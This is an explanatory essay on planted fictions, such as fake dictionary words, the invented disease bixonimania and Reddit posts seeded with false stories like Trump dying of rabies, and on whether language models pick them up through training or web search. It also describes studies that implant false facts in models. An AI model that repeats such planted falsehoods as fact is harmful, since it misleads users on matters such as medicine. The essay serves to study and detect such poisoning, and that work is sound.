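Some real entries have flaws of this kind. In 1903 Rupert Hughes ended the dictionary of musical terms in *The Musical Guide* with *zzxjoanw*. He labeled it Māori, gave its pronunciation as "shaw" and defined it as a drum, a fife or a conclusion. Māori has no *j*, *x* or *z*, no "sh" sound and no consonant clusters, and its syllables end in vowels. The third meaning is a different kind of hint, because the word concludes the dictionary.

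People who knew a lot about words missed these clues for decades. Dmitri Borgmann included *zzxjoanw* in a 1965 book on wordplay and marveled that it had three meanings. A 1974 dictionary of unusual words accepted the drum definition but changed the pronunciation to "ziks-jo'an", so its compiler had noticed a problem and fixed it instead of doubting the entry. Philip Cohen argued in the journal *Word Ways* in 1976 that the word was a hoax, yet a book published in 2005 still defined it as a Māori drum. A model that accepted the word would be making a mistake that experienced people also made. Because the hoax has now been exposed, a model that identified it might only be repeating Cohen.

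The *jungftak* is a less clear case. Futility Closet's *True Love* (2024) quotes the entry from a 1937 Webster's dictionary, which describes "a fabled Persian bird". The male had only a right wing and the female only a left one. In place of the missing wings he had a hook of bone and she had an eyelet, and they had to fasten together to fly. The 1943 version quoted in A Way with Words' *Dictionary Mountweazels* is nearly identical but lacks the word "fabled", so it presents the bird as a real species, which anyone who knows about birds can reject. Fables contain stranger animals than this, so a reader can reject the 1937 version only by knowing Persian mythology well enough to notice that the bird is missing from it.

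The jungftak may not have been a deliberate invention. When the scholar Richard Rex asked the dictionary's publisher about it, an associate editor replied that the word "simply does not show up" in the sources. According to Futility Closet, it was probably a joke, while A Way with Words explains it as a trap for copiers. But a reader pointed out to Futility Closet that Chinese mythology has a bird with one eye and one wing, the *biyiniao*, which, like the jungftak, has to pair up to fly. If somebody garbled that legend and moved it to Persia, the jungftak is an honest mistake rather than a fictitious entry.

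A clue has to be strong to outweigh a good dictionary's record. Bayes's rule gives the calculation:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (frequency of the clue in invented entries ÷ its frequency in genuine ones)

In the dictionary with five invented entries, the odds that a given entry is invented start at about 1 to 20,000. A clue that is 1,000 times as common in invented entries as in genuine ones raises those odds only to 1 to 20, so a careful reader should still trust the entry. The spelling of *zzxjoanw* is much stronger evidence, but it proves only that the entry is wrong, because Hughes could in principle have garbled a real word and attached it to the wrong language instead of inventing one.

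The experts whom Henry Alford consulted about *esquivalience* had a much easier task because they knew that one of six words was probably a fake. The odds that any given word was the fake started at about 1 to 5, and a clue only ten times as common in fakes as in real words would have raised them to 2 to 1. The experts' success doesn't show that they would have doubted *esquivalience* if they had come across it while reading.

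There is some evidence that what models learn from a text depends on its content as well as its source. Slocum and colleagues used the same methods to write documents for every false fact they implanted, yet models learned the plausible facts much more easily than the absurd ones. If only the source mattered, models would have learned all of them equally easily.

### Consistent and random falsehoods

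Unlike a reader, who can weigh a claim before accepting it, the training program makes whatever text comes next more probable, true or false. Yet models trained on contradictory text often assign a higher probability to the correct version. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) investigated when this happens by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with right and wrong worked solutions.

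The main training text had 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version the errors were random. For example, a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, each type of problem had one false rule that produced all its errors. The wrong solutions might always expand a(b + c) as ab + c, for example, instead of ab + ac.

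Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong one that the error-generating program could have written:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The more common method compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which makes models look better than they are. If a problem has twelve possible wrong solutions, a model could give the correct one a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution would then win every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are just as likely.

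In a second training text, each problem appeared with just one solution, right or wrong. The table shows the correct solution's share of the probability for both texts:

| Model's weights | Random errors, main text | One false rule, main text | Random errors, second text | One false rule, second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
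| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The largest of these models favored the correct solutions by about nine percentage points when the errors were random, but did not favor them when the errors followed a consistent false rule. The smaller models' very low scores in the first column are partly an artifact, because even after training only on correct solutions, the smallest model put about a third of its probability on wrong answers it had never seen. The scores just below 50% for the false rule are mostly due to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, since a shorter text tends to get more probability.

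The result was the same in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. The share of correct solutions was 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with a false rule. Krestnikov also tried errors that looked varied but were determined by the last digit of a number in the problem. Models could learn this hidden pattern, and the share of correct solutions fell to 43% to 45%. That doesn't necessarily mean the models preferred the errors, since they may just have been less sure of the arithmetic.

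Since the models had no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood, they favored whichever version was more frequent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution to the correct one in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. Krestnikov also found no preference for the truth with ordinary prose. After training on a mixture of real Wikipedia paragraphs and copies in which every "France" had become "Japan" and every "Paris" had become "Tokyo", models preferred the real paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

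These results come from a revised version of the study. In the first version, from March 2026, Krestnikov argued that models favor the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe, but withdrew this claim after finding that the one-on-one comparison had produced the effect. The revised study has one unexplained exception, in which correct solutions did have an advantage over a single false rule about multiplication. All the models were far smaller than commercial models, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

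A fictitious entry resembles the consistent falsehoods because its copies agree. If twenty people misremember a word's meaning, they will probably get it wrong in different ways, but twenty websites that copy *esquivalience* will all give the same definition. Genuine entries are no easier to predict, either. A model can work out the correct answer to a multiplication problem from other problems, but it can't work out the meaning of most real words from other words, so it has to memorize their definitions much as it memorizes those of invented words.

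An invented word is in some ways even less likely to be corrected in a model's training than Krestnikov's false rules, because there is no correct version of it to learn until somebody exposes it. A trap street usually replaces a real name that appears in other sources. The Manchester map shows "Philpott St" where other maps and address lists show Dickinson Street, so a model should learn the real name because it is more common.

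The comparison is limited because each false rule generated thousands of examples, while a fictitious entry is a single item that the model may not learn at all. The experiment suggests only that training won't remove a well-made entry for being false. An entry like *zzxjoanw* could be different, because a model that has learned how Māori words look will give it a very low probability, much like a random error. But Meeus and colleagues found that models memorize odd passages more easily than predictable ones, so the word's strangeness could make it both easier to memorize and less believable.

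### Learning which sources to trust

Real training text contains clues about reliability that Krestnikov's mathematics lacked. Statements in an encyclopedia agree with the rest of a model's training text more often than rumors on a message board do, so a model could in principle learn to rely more on the encyclopedia. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights.

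The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and wrote one-line definitions that linked each alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. The tags were random strings of six characters, so the model couldn't have learned anything about them beforehand.

In the first stage of finetuning, the model trained on definitions of aliases and on questions and answers about those aliases. Each definition had one of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag stated that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but with no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model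 for treating the tags differently.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag, so it had learned more from the source that had been right before. The researchers call the difference "small but significant", and it appeared across 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, but the results for T5, which has a different design, were unclear.

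One result makes it harder to describe this as trust. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to rely on the reliable one.

Another variation is closer to a false entry in a good dictionary. The researchers made definitions with the reliable tag true for 95% of aliases and false for the rest, and did the reverse for the unreliable tag. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model was more likely to repeat a false definition that had the reliable tag than a true one that had the unreliable tag. It did this even though it had also trained on five questions and answers about each person, which contradicted the false definition. A careful reader would have rejected the definition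 of xyz as Cleopatra after learning that xyz was a man born in the nineteenth century.

That is evidence for step 4, because the source had more influence than the other evidence when the two disagreed. But it comes from a fairly small model and an artificial set of definitions, and the question closely resembled those definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that nobody had yet reproduced the effect with the kind of text companies use for training. Dictionaries also don't put a tag in front of every definition, so a model would have to recognize dictionary definitions by their format, such as the part of speech in italics and the etymology at the end. An editor who invents a word copies that format exactly.

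Other work suggests that such cues matter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Allen-Zhu and Li put a fixed string at the start of useful training documents, which helped the model answer questions about them. Krestnikov cites another 2024 study, by Li, Cao and colleagues, as showing that models tend to follow the more formal and better-written text when sources conflict. But Penman and others found that models often learn the content of documents openly labeled as false, though such a label would seem to be an even clearer cue.

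### Sources and formatting in the prompt

Models also prefer some sources over others among those they read while answering. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about the same invented subject, such as a person, place or organization. The tables disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose which version to accept. The researchers first left out the sources, then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user.

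They measured the effect of the sources by subtraction:

source preference = P(version A, with sources named) − P(version A, without sources)

In a hypothetical example, if a model gives version A a probability of 0.50 at first and 0.70 after A is attributed to a civil registry and B to an anonymous account, the preference is 0.20. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both private people and social media users. Across all the models, government ranked first and newspapers second. Every model also preferred a version with any named source to one without, and models tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

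Everything in the tables was invented, so no version was true, and the models had only the source to go on. A sensible person would also choose the civil registry. The study uses flawless entries to measure how much a model relies on the source when it has no other evidence. These results don't show that the models put authority above truth.

However, Schuster and colleagues found that repeating the less credible source's version could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source, although a claim is no more credible when the same account repeats it. A search can return several copies of one fictitious definition, and a model may treat them as independent confirmation. The researchers developed a finetuning method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

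Their study didn't include dictionaries or encyclopedias, and it presented all the information in plain tables, so the writing style could not influence the models. In a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues studied false medical claims in more natural text. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, they used conversations from forums and social media, real hospital discharge notes to which they had added one false recommendation, and 300 simulated cases that doctors had checked. In one note, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the false recommendation told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to "drink cold milk".

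Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the discharge notes fooled models more often than the social media conversations did. HLTH puts the study at nine models and over a million prompts, while Reuters gives 20 models and HealthExec adds that they received more than 3.4 million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be harder to fool, with exceptions.

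Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. Comparing discharge notes with forum posts doesn't establish that by itself, because they differ in more than style. A false recommendation in a discharge note is surrounded by accurate medical text, while doctors may have already debunked a false forum claim many times online. To isolate the effect of style, a tester would have to put the same false claim into both a discharge note and a forum post.

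The discharge notes are nevertheless closer to a mountweazel than anything in the other studies, since each note is reliable except for one invented item. They also test judgment better than *esquivalience*, a word that nothing else a model learned could contradict. A model that has learned how doctors treat internal bleeding has some reason to question the advice to drink milk. It would help to know how often busy doctors miss the same invented items.

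### Reporting an entry without endorsing it

The clearest sign that a model separates authority from truth would be an answer that includes both the entry's claim and a warning that it may be false. Asked about *zzxjoanw*, a model might reply that Hughes lists it as a Māori word for a drum, but that the spelling is impossible in Māori and the entry is probably wrong. The model can give this answer only if it has learned where the claim came from and a reason to question it.

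A model that learned the entry in training may be unable to identify where the claim came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the internal numbers their model produced while answering. The classifier succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but not with the usual order of tag, alias and name. So a source can influence what a model learns without the model keeping a usable record of it. A dictionary's title may be hundreds of pages away from an entry, so the model is even less likely to connect them. The problem is smaller when the model reads the entry during the conversation, since the title can be right next to it.

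Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably show which ones it favors in practice. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 pairs of source types. In 38 of the 195 combinations, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between tables. Most models also gave little probability to the option "Can't be answered", although the tables contained nothing that could settle the question. The average was 0.2% for OLMo 2 32B and 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B. Qwen's average fell to 45.8% when the researchers named the sources.

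A model that labels everything unfamiliar as doubtful would also fail, so a fair test needs three kinds of dictionary entry: flawed inventions, flawless inventions and genuine rare words. Some of the genuine words should look odd, like *qaraqalpaq*. The flawed and flawless inventions can come in pairs that differ only in the flaw, such as two supposed Māori words for a drum, one containing an *x* and the other following Māori spelling. The tester must check that neither is a real word. The tester must also ask the model, in separate conversations, whether Māori uses the letter *x*, because missing the clue should count against a model only if it can answer that question correctly.

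Then the tester shows the model each entry under the dictionary's name and asks what meaning the dictionary gives and whether it is likely to be right. Suppose, in an imaginary test with 100 entries of each kind, that the model reports every meaning accurately. If it rates 70 of the flawed inventions, 10 of the flawless ones and 8 of the genuine words as doubtful, it is responding to the flaws. If the counts are 70, 65 and 62, it is mostly responding to the rarity of the words. A careful reader would also have accepted the 90 flawless inventions that the model accepts in the first case, so accepting them is not a failure.

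Helene and Charlton Laird were rightly cautious about *zzxjoanw* long before Cohen exposed it. They included the word in their 1957 book *The Tree of Language*, but they could not find it in other dictionaries and added that "perhaps Mr. Hughes is having his little joke".

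## Fictions found by searching the web

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a fictitious entry it has never learned, because it answers from the pages it finds. Those pages can be very recent. GZERO Media tested Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, during the 2024 Grammy Awards. Minutes after Miley Cyrus won her first Grammy, Perplexity reported the win and cited news stories that had just appeared.

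In the pretraining experiments, models needed many copies of a fiction before they could say much about it, but a model that searches the web needs only one page. An invented name also makes that page easy to find. A page about a newly invented disease may be the only one on the web that mentions it, whereas a false page about the causes of sore eyes competes with thousands of accurate ones.

### Telling retrieval from training

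A tester can start by switching off the search tool, most reliably through the AI company's interface for programmers, which lets the tester choose the model's tools. If the model still gives details that nobody could guess, its weights must hold them. If the details disappear, the search probably supplied them, but the weights may hold them too. The *Hubble* experiments showed that a model can have learned a biography and still fail to produce it from the name alone.

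Dates can settle some cases without a new test. Developers usually state when a model's training data ends, and a model cannot have learned a text written after that. Azamfirei, Kudchadkar and Fackler (2023), in *Large language models and the perils of their hallucinations*, applied this reasoning to ChatGPT's summary of three medical studies. The studies were published in 2023, but ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021 and it could not access the internet, so it must have made the summary up.

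Comparing a fiction's date with the end of the training data can show that the model found the fiction by searching, but not that it learned it in training. If the fiction is older than the end of the training data, the model may have learned it, found it by searching, or both. Companies sometimes replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, so the tester has to know which model gave the answer.

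If a tester opens a cited page and finds the invented details there, that is good evidence that the chatbot fetched the page, though the model might also have learned the details in training. An unchecked citation is weaker evidence, because chatbots can make up references or cite real pages that don't support the claim.

The most informative check is to change one detail on the page, or failing that to remove the page, and then ask the chatbot again. Suppose a publisher changes an invented photographer's year of birth on its website from 1942 to 1943. If the chatbot's answer changes to 1943 a few days later, the chatbot is using the page, since its weights could not have picked up the change so quickly. If the answer stays at 1942, the chatbot may have learned it in training, but it may also be using an old copy stored by the search engine or another website that copied the page before the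 change.

The Slovak weather service ran a test of this kind on a website it suspected of taking its data. It falsified one mountain's temperature, and the website soon showed the same figure. The website could have attributed a correct temperature to its own thermometer, but the false one could only have come from the weather service. The speed of the change showed that the website was still taking the data.

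### Bixonimania

The best-known planted fiction that chatbots have repeated is bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it with her team to show students how text travels from the web into chatbots. It was never an entry in a reference work. Even the name was a clue that the condition was fake, because doctors use the ending *-mania* for psychiatric disorders.

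According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts on Medium and two preprints, which are papers not yet peer-reviewed. The first post, "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", appeared on 16 March 2024, and the preprints followed in April and May. The preprints listed Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name roughly means "lying loser", as lead author, with a post at a nonexistent university.

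The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a program that supposedly recognized the condition in photographs with 92% accuracy, then calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature", and the acknowledgments thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise.

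The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", funded by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". It also contains errors that a reader could catch without getting the jokes. The trial found the strongest effect in people with skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale it refers to only has types I to VI. Both preprints define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is the range from green to red.

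In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light and advised seeing an ophthalmologist. Perplexity estimated that one person in 90,000 had it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discolored eyelids and blue light.

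The order of events matters for working out how the chatbots came by the disease:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| April 2024, before the 15th | Copilot and Gemini describe bixonimania as real |
| 15 April 2024 | The team submits the first preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes a paper that cites the second preprint |
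| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls bixonimania probably made up, then calls it real a few days later |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Osmanovic Thunström thinks the models learned of the made-up disease mainly through training. In the Scientific American podcast *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she told Rachel Feltman that language models are built on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's enormous archive of web pages, and that whatever goes into it comes out as information. *Bixonimania*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, also says that training pipelines took in the preprints alongside genuine medical literature, but it gives no evidence.

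Training almost certainly cannot explain the answers of April 2024. Copilot and Gemini gave those answers less than a month after the first blog post, and in that time a developer would have had to collect the post, train a model on it, test the model and release it. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model that April, was trained on data that ended in December 2023. The experiments in which researchers planted a known number of copies also suggest that a couple of blog posts would have been far too few for a model to learn much from.

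Retrieval easily explains the answers. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Perplexity routinely searches the web. Osmanovic Thunström said in the same interview that chatbots are connected to the internet and take in information in real time. The chatbots are unlikely to have guessed, since nothing in the word *bixonimania* suggests eyelids or blue light. ChatGPT's answers are the least certain case, because if a user named the disease and listed the symptoms, ChatGPT could have agreed without having found or learned anything.

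Copilot and Gemini first described bixonimania before either preprint was online, so their answers show only that they relied on a blog post. This timing also weakens the common criticism that the chatbots overlooked the mention of Starfleet Academy and the sentence admitting that the paper was made up.

Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 appears in the first preprint, but that doesn't prove it came from there. A blog post about how many people suffer from bixonimania may well have given the same number. Even if a chatbot found the preprint, it may not have received the jokes, because search software often gives a model only part of a page. The preprint's summary contains the figure but no admission that the disease is invented.

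When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms without naming the disease, the chatbot started with conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out, it asked whether she had been spending time in front of a screen. She said yes and mentioned blue-light glasses, and it went through several other conditions before suggesting bixonimania. Each clue would have brought a search closer to the wording of the planted pages. A patient in the same conversation might have found the result more convincing than a direct answer, because the chatbot seemed to have considered the alternatives first.

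### Two years later

The answers from 2026 are harder to explain because developers had by then released models with training data that ended well after May 2024. A chatbot could have learned about bixonimania in training, searched for it, or done both. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT told *Nature* in March 2026 that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but described it as a real disease a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

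The two searches may have returned different pages, or the question may have been worded differently. Either seems likelier than the company having replaced the model, though that can happen within a few days. Chance may also have played a part, because a model picks its words partly at random. To find out whether the model had learned about the disease in training, somebody would have had to ask the same model about it repeatedly with search switched off, and also ask about invented diseases that nobody had published, as controls. No such test of bixonimania seems to exist.

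After *Nature* published its report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. Developers need not have retrained them, since a search for the disease's name now returned articles about the hoax. The server withdrew *Bixonimania* three days after the report, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content", so we can't separate the effect of removing the preprints on later answers from the effect of the report.

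### The doctors who cited it

People also repeated the fiction. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. In a passage on screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light and cited the second preprint. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the paper in November 2024 and retracted it 16 months later, after *Nature* asked about it. According to Tangermann, the retraction notice mentions three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease".

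The sentence in *Cureus* is in one respect worse than the preprint, because it repeats the claim without any of the jokes that could have warned a chatbot. A chatbot that found only the *Cureus* paper would have seen three dermatologists describing an emerging condition in a peer-reviewed journal, which looks like independent support even though the claim comes from the same invention. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more confident about the disease. That is plausible, because models favor credible sources and repeated claims, but she did not describe comparing answers from before and after the paper appeared.

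Accounts of the hoax also contained errors. In May 2026 a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central traced the number to OpenAI's unrelated estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

### A president's death from rabies

In June 2026, AI answers from the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the answer dated the death to 7 June and cited two websites, one called WKNA49 and one whose address used the name of ABC News.

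The story came from r/poisonAI, a Reddit group whose members post falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the group began in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers. One joke post said that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after a bite to the urethra. A planted post quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* said that Trump had caught the disease from Vance. Tom's Guide was partly fooled too, because it described WKNA49 as an official news channel, which it is not.

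The dates and citations suggest that DuckDuckGo's AI retrieved the false story of Trump's death from the web, although OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) seems to attribute the answer to poisoned training data. That source is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. The OECD had recorded the incident by 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, and DuckDuckGo's answer cited the pages it relied on. AdNews reports that the planted posts affected DuckDuckGo's answers only temporarily. This also suggests retrieval, because search results can change overnight, whereas a falsehood in a model's weights would normally last until the developer changed the model.

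The web had no honest pages about bixonimania, but it had plenty of evidence that Trump was alive. Most of that evidence did not mention rabies, because newspapers had no reason to report that the president did not have the disease. A search for "Trump" and "rabies" would therefore mostly have found pages that told the false story. A search for what the president did on 8 June would probably have found accurate news.

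Chatbots do better when reliable sources have already corrected a false claim. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, helped write 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. NPR put the questions to popular chatbots and large search engines, and the chatbots did "surprisingly well". But journalists had covered these events and NewsGuard had fact-checked the claims, so a search could find the correction along with the falsehood, which is not possible for a fictitious entry that is still secret.

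### Invented searches on Google and Bing

The same mechanism can detect copying, as Google showed before chatbots could search the web. In 2010 its engineers noticed that Microsoft's Bing was returning some of the same results as Google, even for misspelled words. The engineers made up about 100 search terms, such as "hiybbprqag", that nobody would type and that matched no useful page on either search engine. For each term, they put an unrelated real page at the top of Google's results. The page for "hiybbprqag" was about theater seats in Los Angeles.

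In December 2010, about 20 Google engineers took home laptops running Microsoft's Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar, searched Google for invented terms and clicked on the planted results. Within a few weeks, Bing was showing the planted page for nine of the terms. The theater page that Google had planted for "hiybbprqag" had no other connection with the term, so even one match was hard to explain by chance.

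Google announced in February 2011 that Bing was copying its results. Microsoft replied that one of the about 1,000 signals it used to rank pages was data on which links people clicked, collected from customers who had agreed to share it. The nine matches are consistent with both accounts. The trap showed that information had passed from Google's results to Bing, but it may have come through the engineers' own clicks, without Bing ever fetching a page of Google's results. The failure of the other 91 terms doesn't show that Bing ignored them, since a few clicks on a link may have been too weak a signal to affect its ranking.

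### Apostrophes in song lyrics

Genius, a website where users write out song lyrics, suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in the boxes above the search results. To detect copying, Genius began mixing straight and curly apostrophes in some of its lyrics in 2016, always in the same order. The second, fifth, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes were curly and the others straight. If a straight apostrophe stands for a dot and a curly one for a dash, the first 22 spell "red handed" in Morse code.

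Someone choosing between the two kinds of apostrophe at random would have a 1 in 2²² chance of producing this pattern, or about 1 in 4.2 million. Real transcribers are even less likely to produce it, because they usually stick to one kind. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Genius had found the pattern in more than 100 songs on Google.

The pattern was strong evidence that the text had started out on Genius, but it didn't show who had copied it. Google said that it licensed its lyrics from other companies and did not take them from websites. One of those companies, LyricFind, said that it might have unknowingly picked up Genius's version from another source. The courts dismissed Genius's lawsuit without having to decide between these accounts, because its claims were in substance about copyright and others owned the copyright in the songs.

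A pattern of curly and straight apostrophes doesn't mislead readers as a false lyric would, but it is a fragile trap for language models. Developers often convert curly apostrophes to straight ones when they clean up training text, which erases the pattern. A chatbot that paraphrases a song will also lose it, even if it fetched the page from Genius.

### Reddit's test post

Reddit used a similar trap against Perplexity. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three other companies in a federal court in New York, accusing the three of collecting Reddit's content from Google's search results without permission. According to the complaint, Reddit created a test post accessible only to Google's search crawler, the program that collects pages for its search engine. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents. Reddit argued that Perplexity or one of the other defendants must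 have taken them from Google's results.

Reddit's test post was more precise than a fiction planted on an open page, which anybody might have copied. Like a canary trap, it narrowed down how the text could have reached Perplexity by controlling who received it. The conclusion depends on Reddit's claim that no other program could reach the post, and on the test question not having given the contents away. A court would want Reddit's server records as well as Perplexity's answers. A second test post, hidden from Google too, would have been a useful control, because Perplexity should have been unable to repeat it.

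If Reddit's account is right, the trap shows that somebody fetched the post, directly or through Google, and passed its contents to Perplexity's software. It doesn't show that anybody trained a model on the post, which is very unlikely given that only a few hours passed. Perplexity relied on this distinction in its public defense, saying that it summarizes and cites Reddit discussions but does not train models on them. Reddit does not need to prove training, because its complaint is about how the defendants obtained the text.

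A company may also keep a page fetched for a search and train a model on it later, which nobody could tell from an answer given on the day of the search. Some companies use separate crawlers for search and training. OpenAI, for example, uses OAI-SearchBot for search and GPTBot to collect training text. A website's owner could send each crawler a different invented detail, wait for a model whose training data ended after the visits, and ask it about the page with search switched off. If the model gave the detail that only GPTBot had received, that would be some evidence of training. If it gave neither, the owner would learn very little, because models seldom retain a detail that appears only once in their training data.

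## What a planted fiction can prove about training data

A publisher that finds its invented word in a chatbot's answers, with search switched off, may want to accuse the developer of taking its dictionary. The accusation rests on four claims, and each can be false even if all the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|
| The model knows the fiction. | It made a lucky guess. |
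| The developer trained it on text containing the fiction. | The model pieced the answer together from similar text. |
| That text came from the publisher's work. | It came from somebody else's copy, or from another model's answers. |
| The developer used the work unlawfully. | The developer had a licence, or the law allowed the use. |

Control entries show how often a model guesses correctly, so a publisher can usually tell whether a model's knowledge of a planted entry is more than a guess. But even a word-for-word quotation does not by itself prove that the model was trained on the entry. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish exactly when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training text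 and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages.

In most of these cases, near-identical copies or shorter pieces of the passage had survived the deletion, or the passage was easy to predict, like a run of numbers. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, only about 1% of the passages remained. A model can't predict an arbitrary detail, such as a nonexistent photographer coming from Bangs, Ohio, the way it can continue a run of numbers, so this finding weakens the evidence from a planted fiction less than the evidence from ordinary prose.

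### Why ordinary tests cannot bound their false positives

Most membership inference tests, which try to determine whether a model was trained on a text, look for unusually low loss on that text. A positive result is convincing only if the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it rarely flags a model that wasn't trained on the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model.

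In one thought experiment, a developer has collected a training set that includes a certain article. The developer tosses a coin, removes the article if the coin lands heads, and trains a model. The false positive rate is the chance that the test wrongly indicates that a model trained without the article was trained on it. Measuring this rate would require training many models without the article. Outsiders don't know what else is in the training set, and they couldn't afford the training even if they did.

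Researchers have tried to solve this problem by testing the model on text it can't have seen, such as articles published after its training data ended. But newer articles mention newer events, and may be harder to predict for that reason alone. The older article then looks familiar by comparison, whether or not the model trained on it.

Other articles are a poor guide even without this difference in dates. In an artificial example from Zhang and colleagues, models trained without a certain article have a loss on it of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance during training, while their loss on every other unseen article is always 1. A tester who accuses the developer whenever the loss is below 0.5 will be wrong about this article half the time, but would conclude from checking all the other articles that the method is never wrong.

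Comparing articles from just before and just after the end of the training data reduces the difference in dates, but it can only help publishers with text from that short period. The developer may also have collected a newspaper's articles a year earlier than everything else, in which case none of the tested articles was in the training data.

A third approach compares a published work with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and that publishing a work changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every page of the novels from the training data, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the name appears in reviews, fan sites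 and encyclopedia articles. The comparison would make it look as if the developer had trained on the books.

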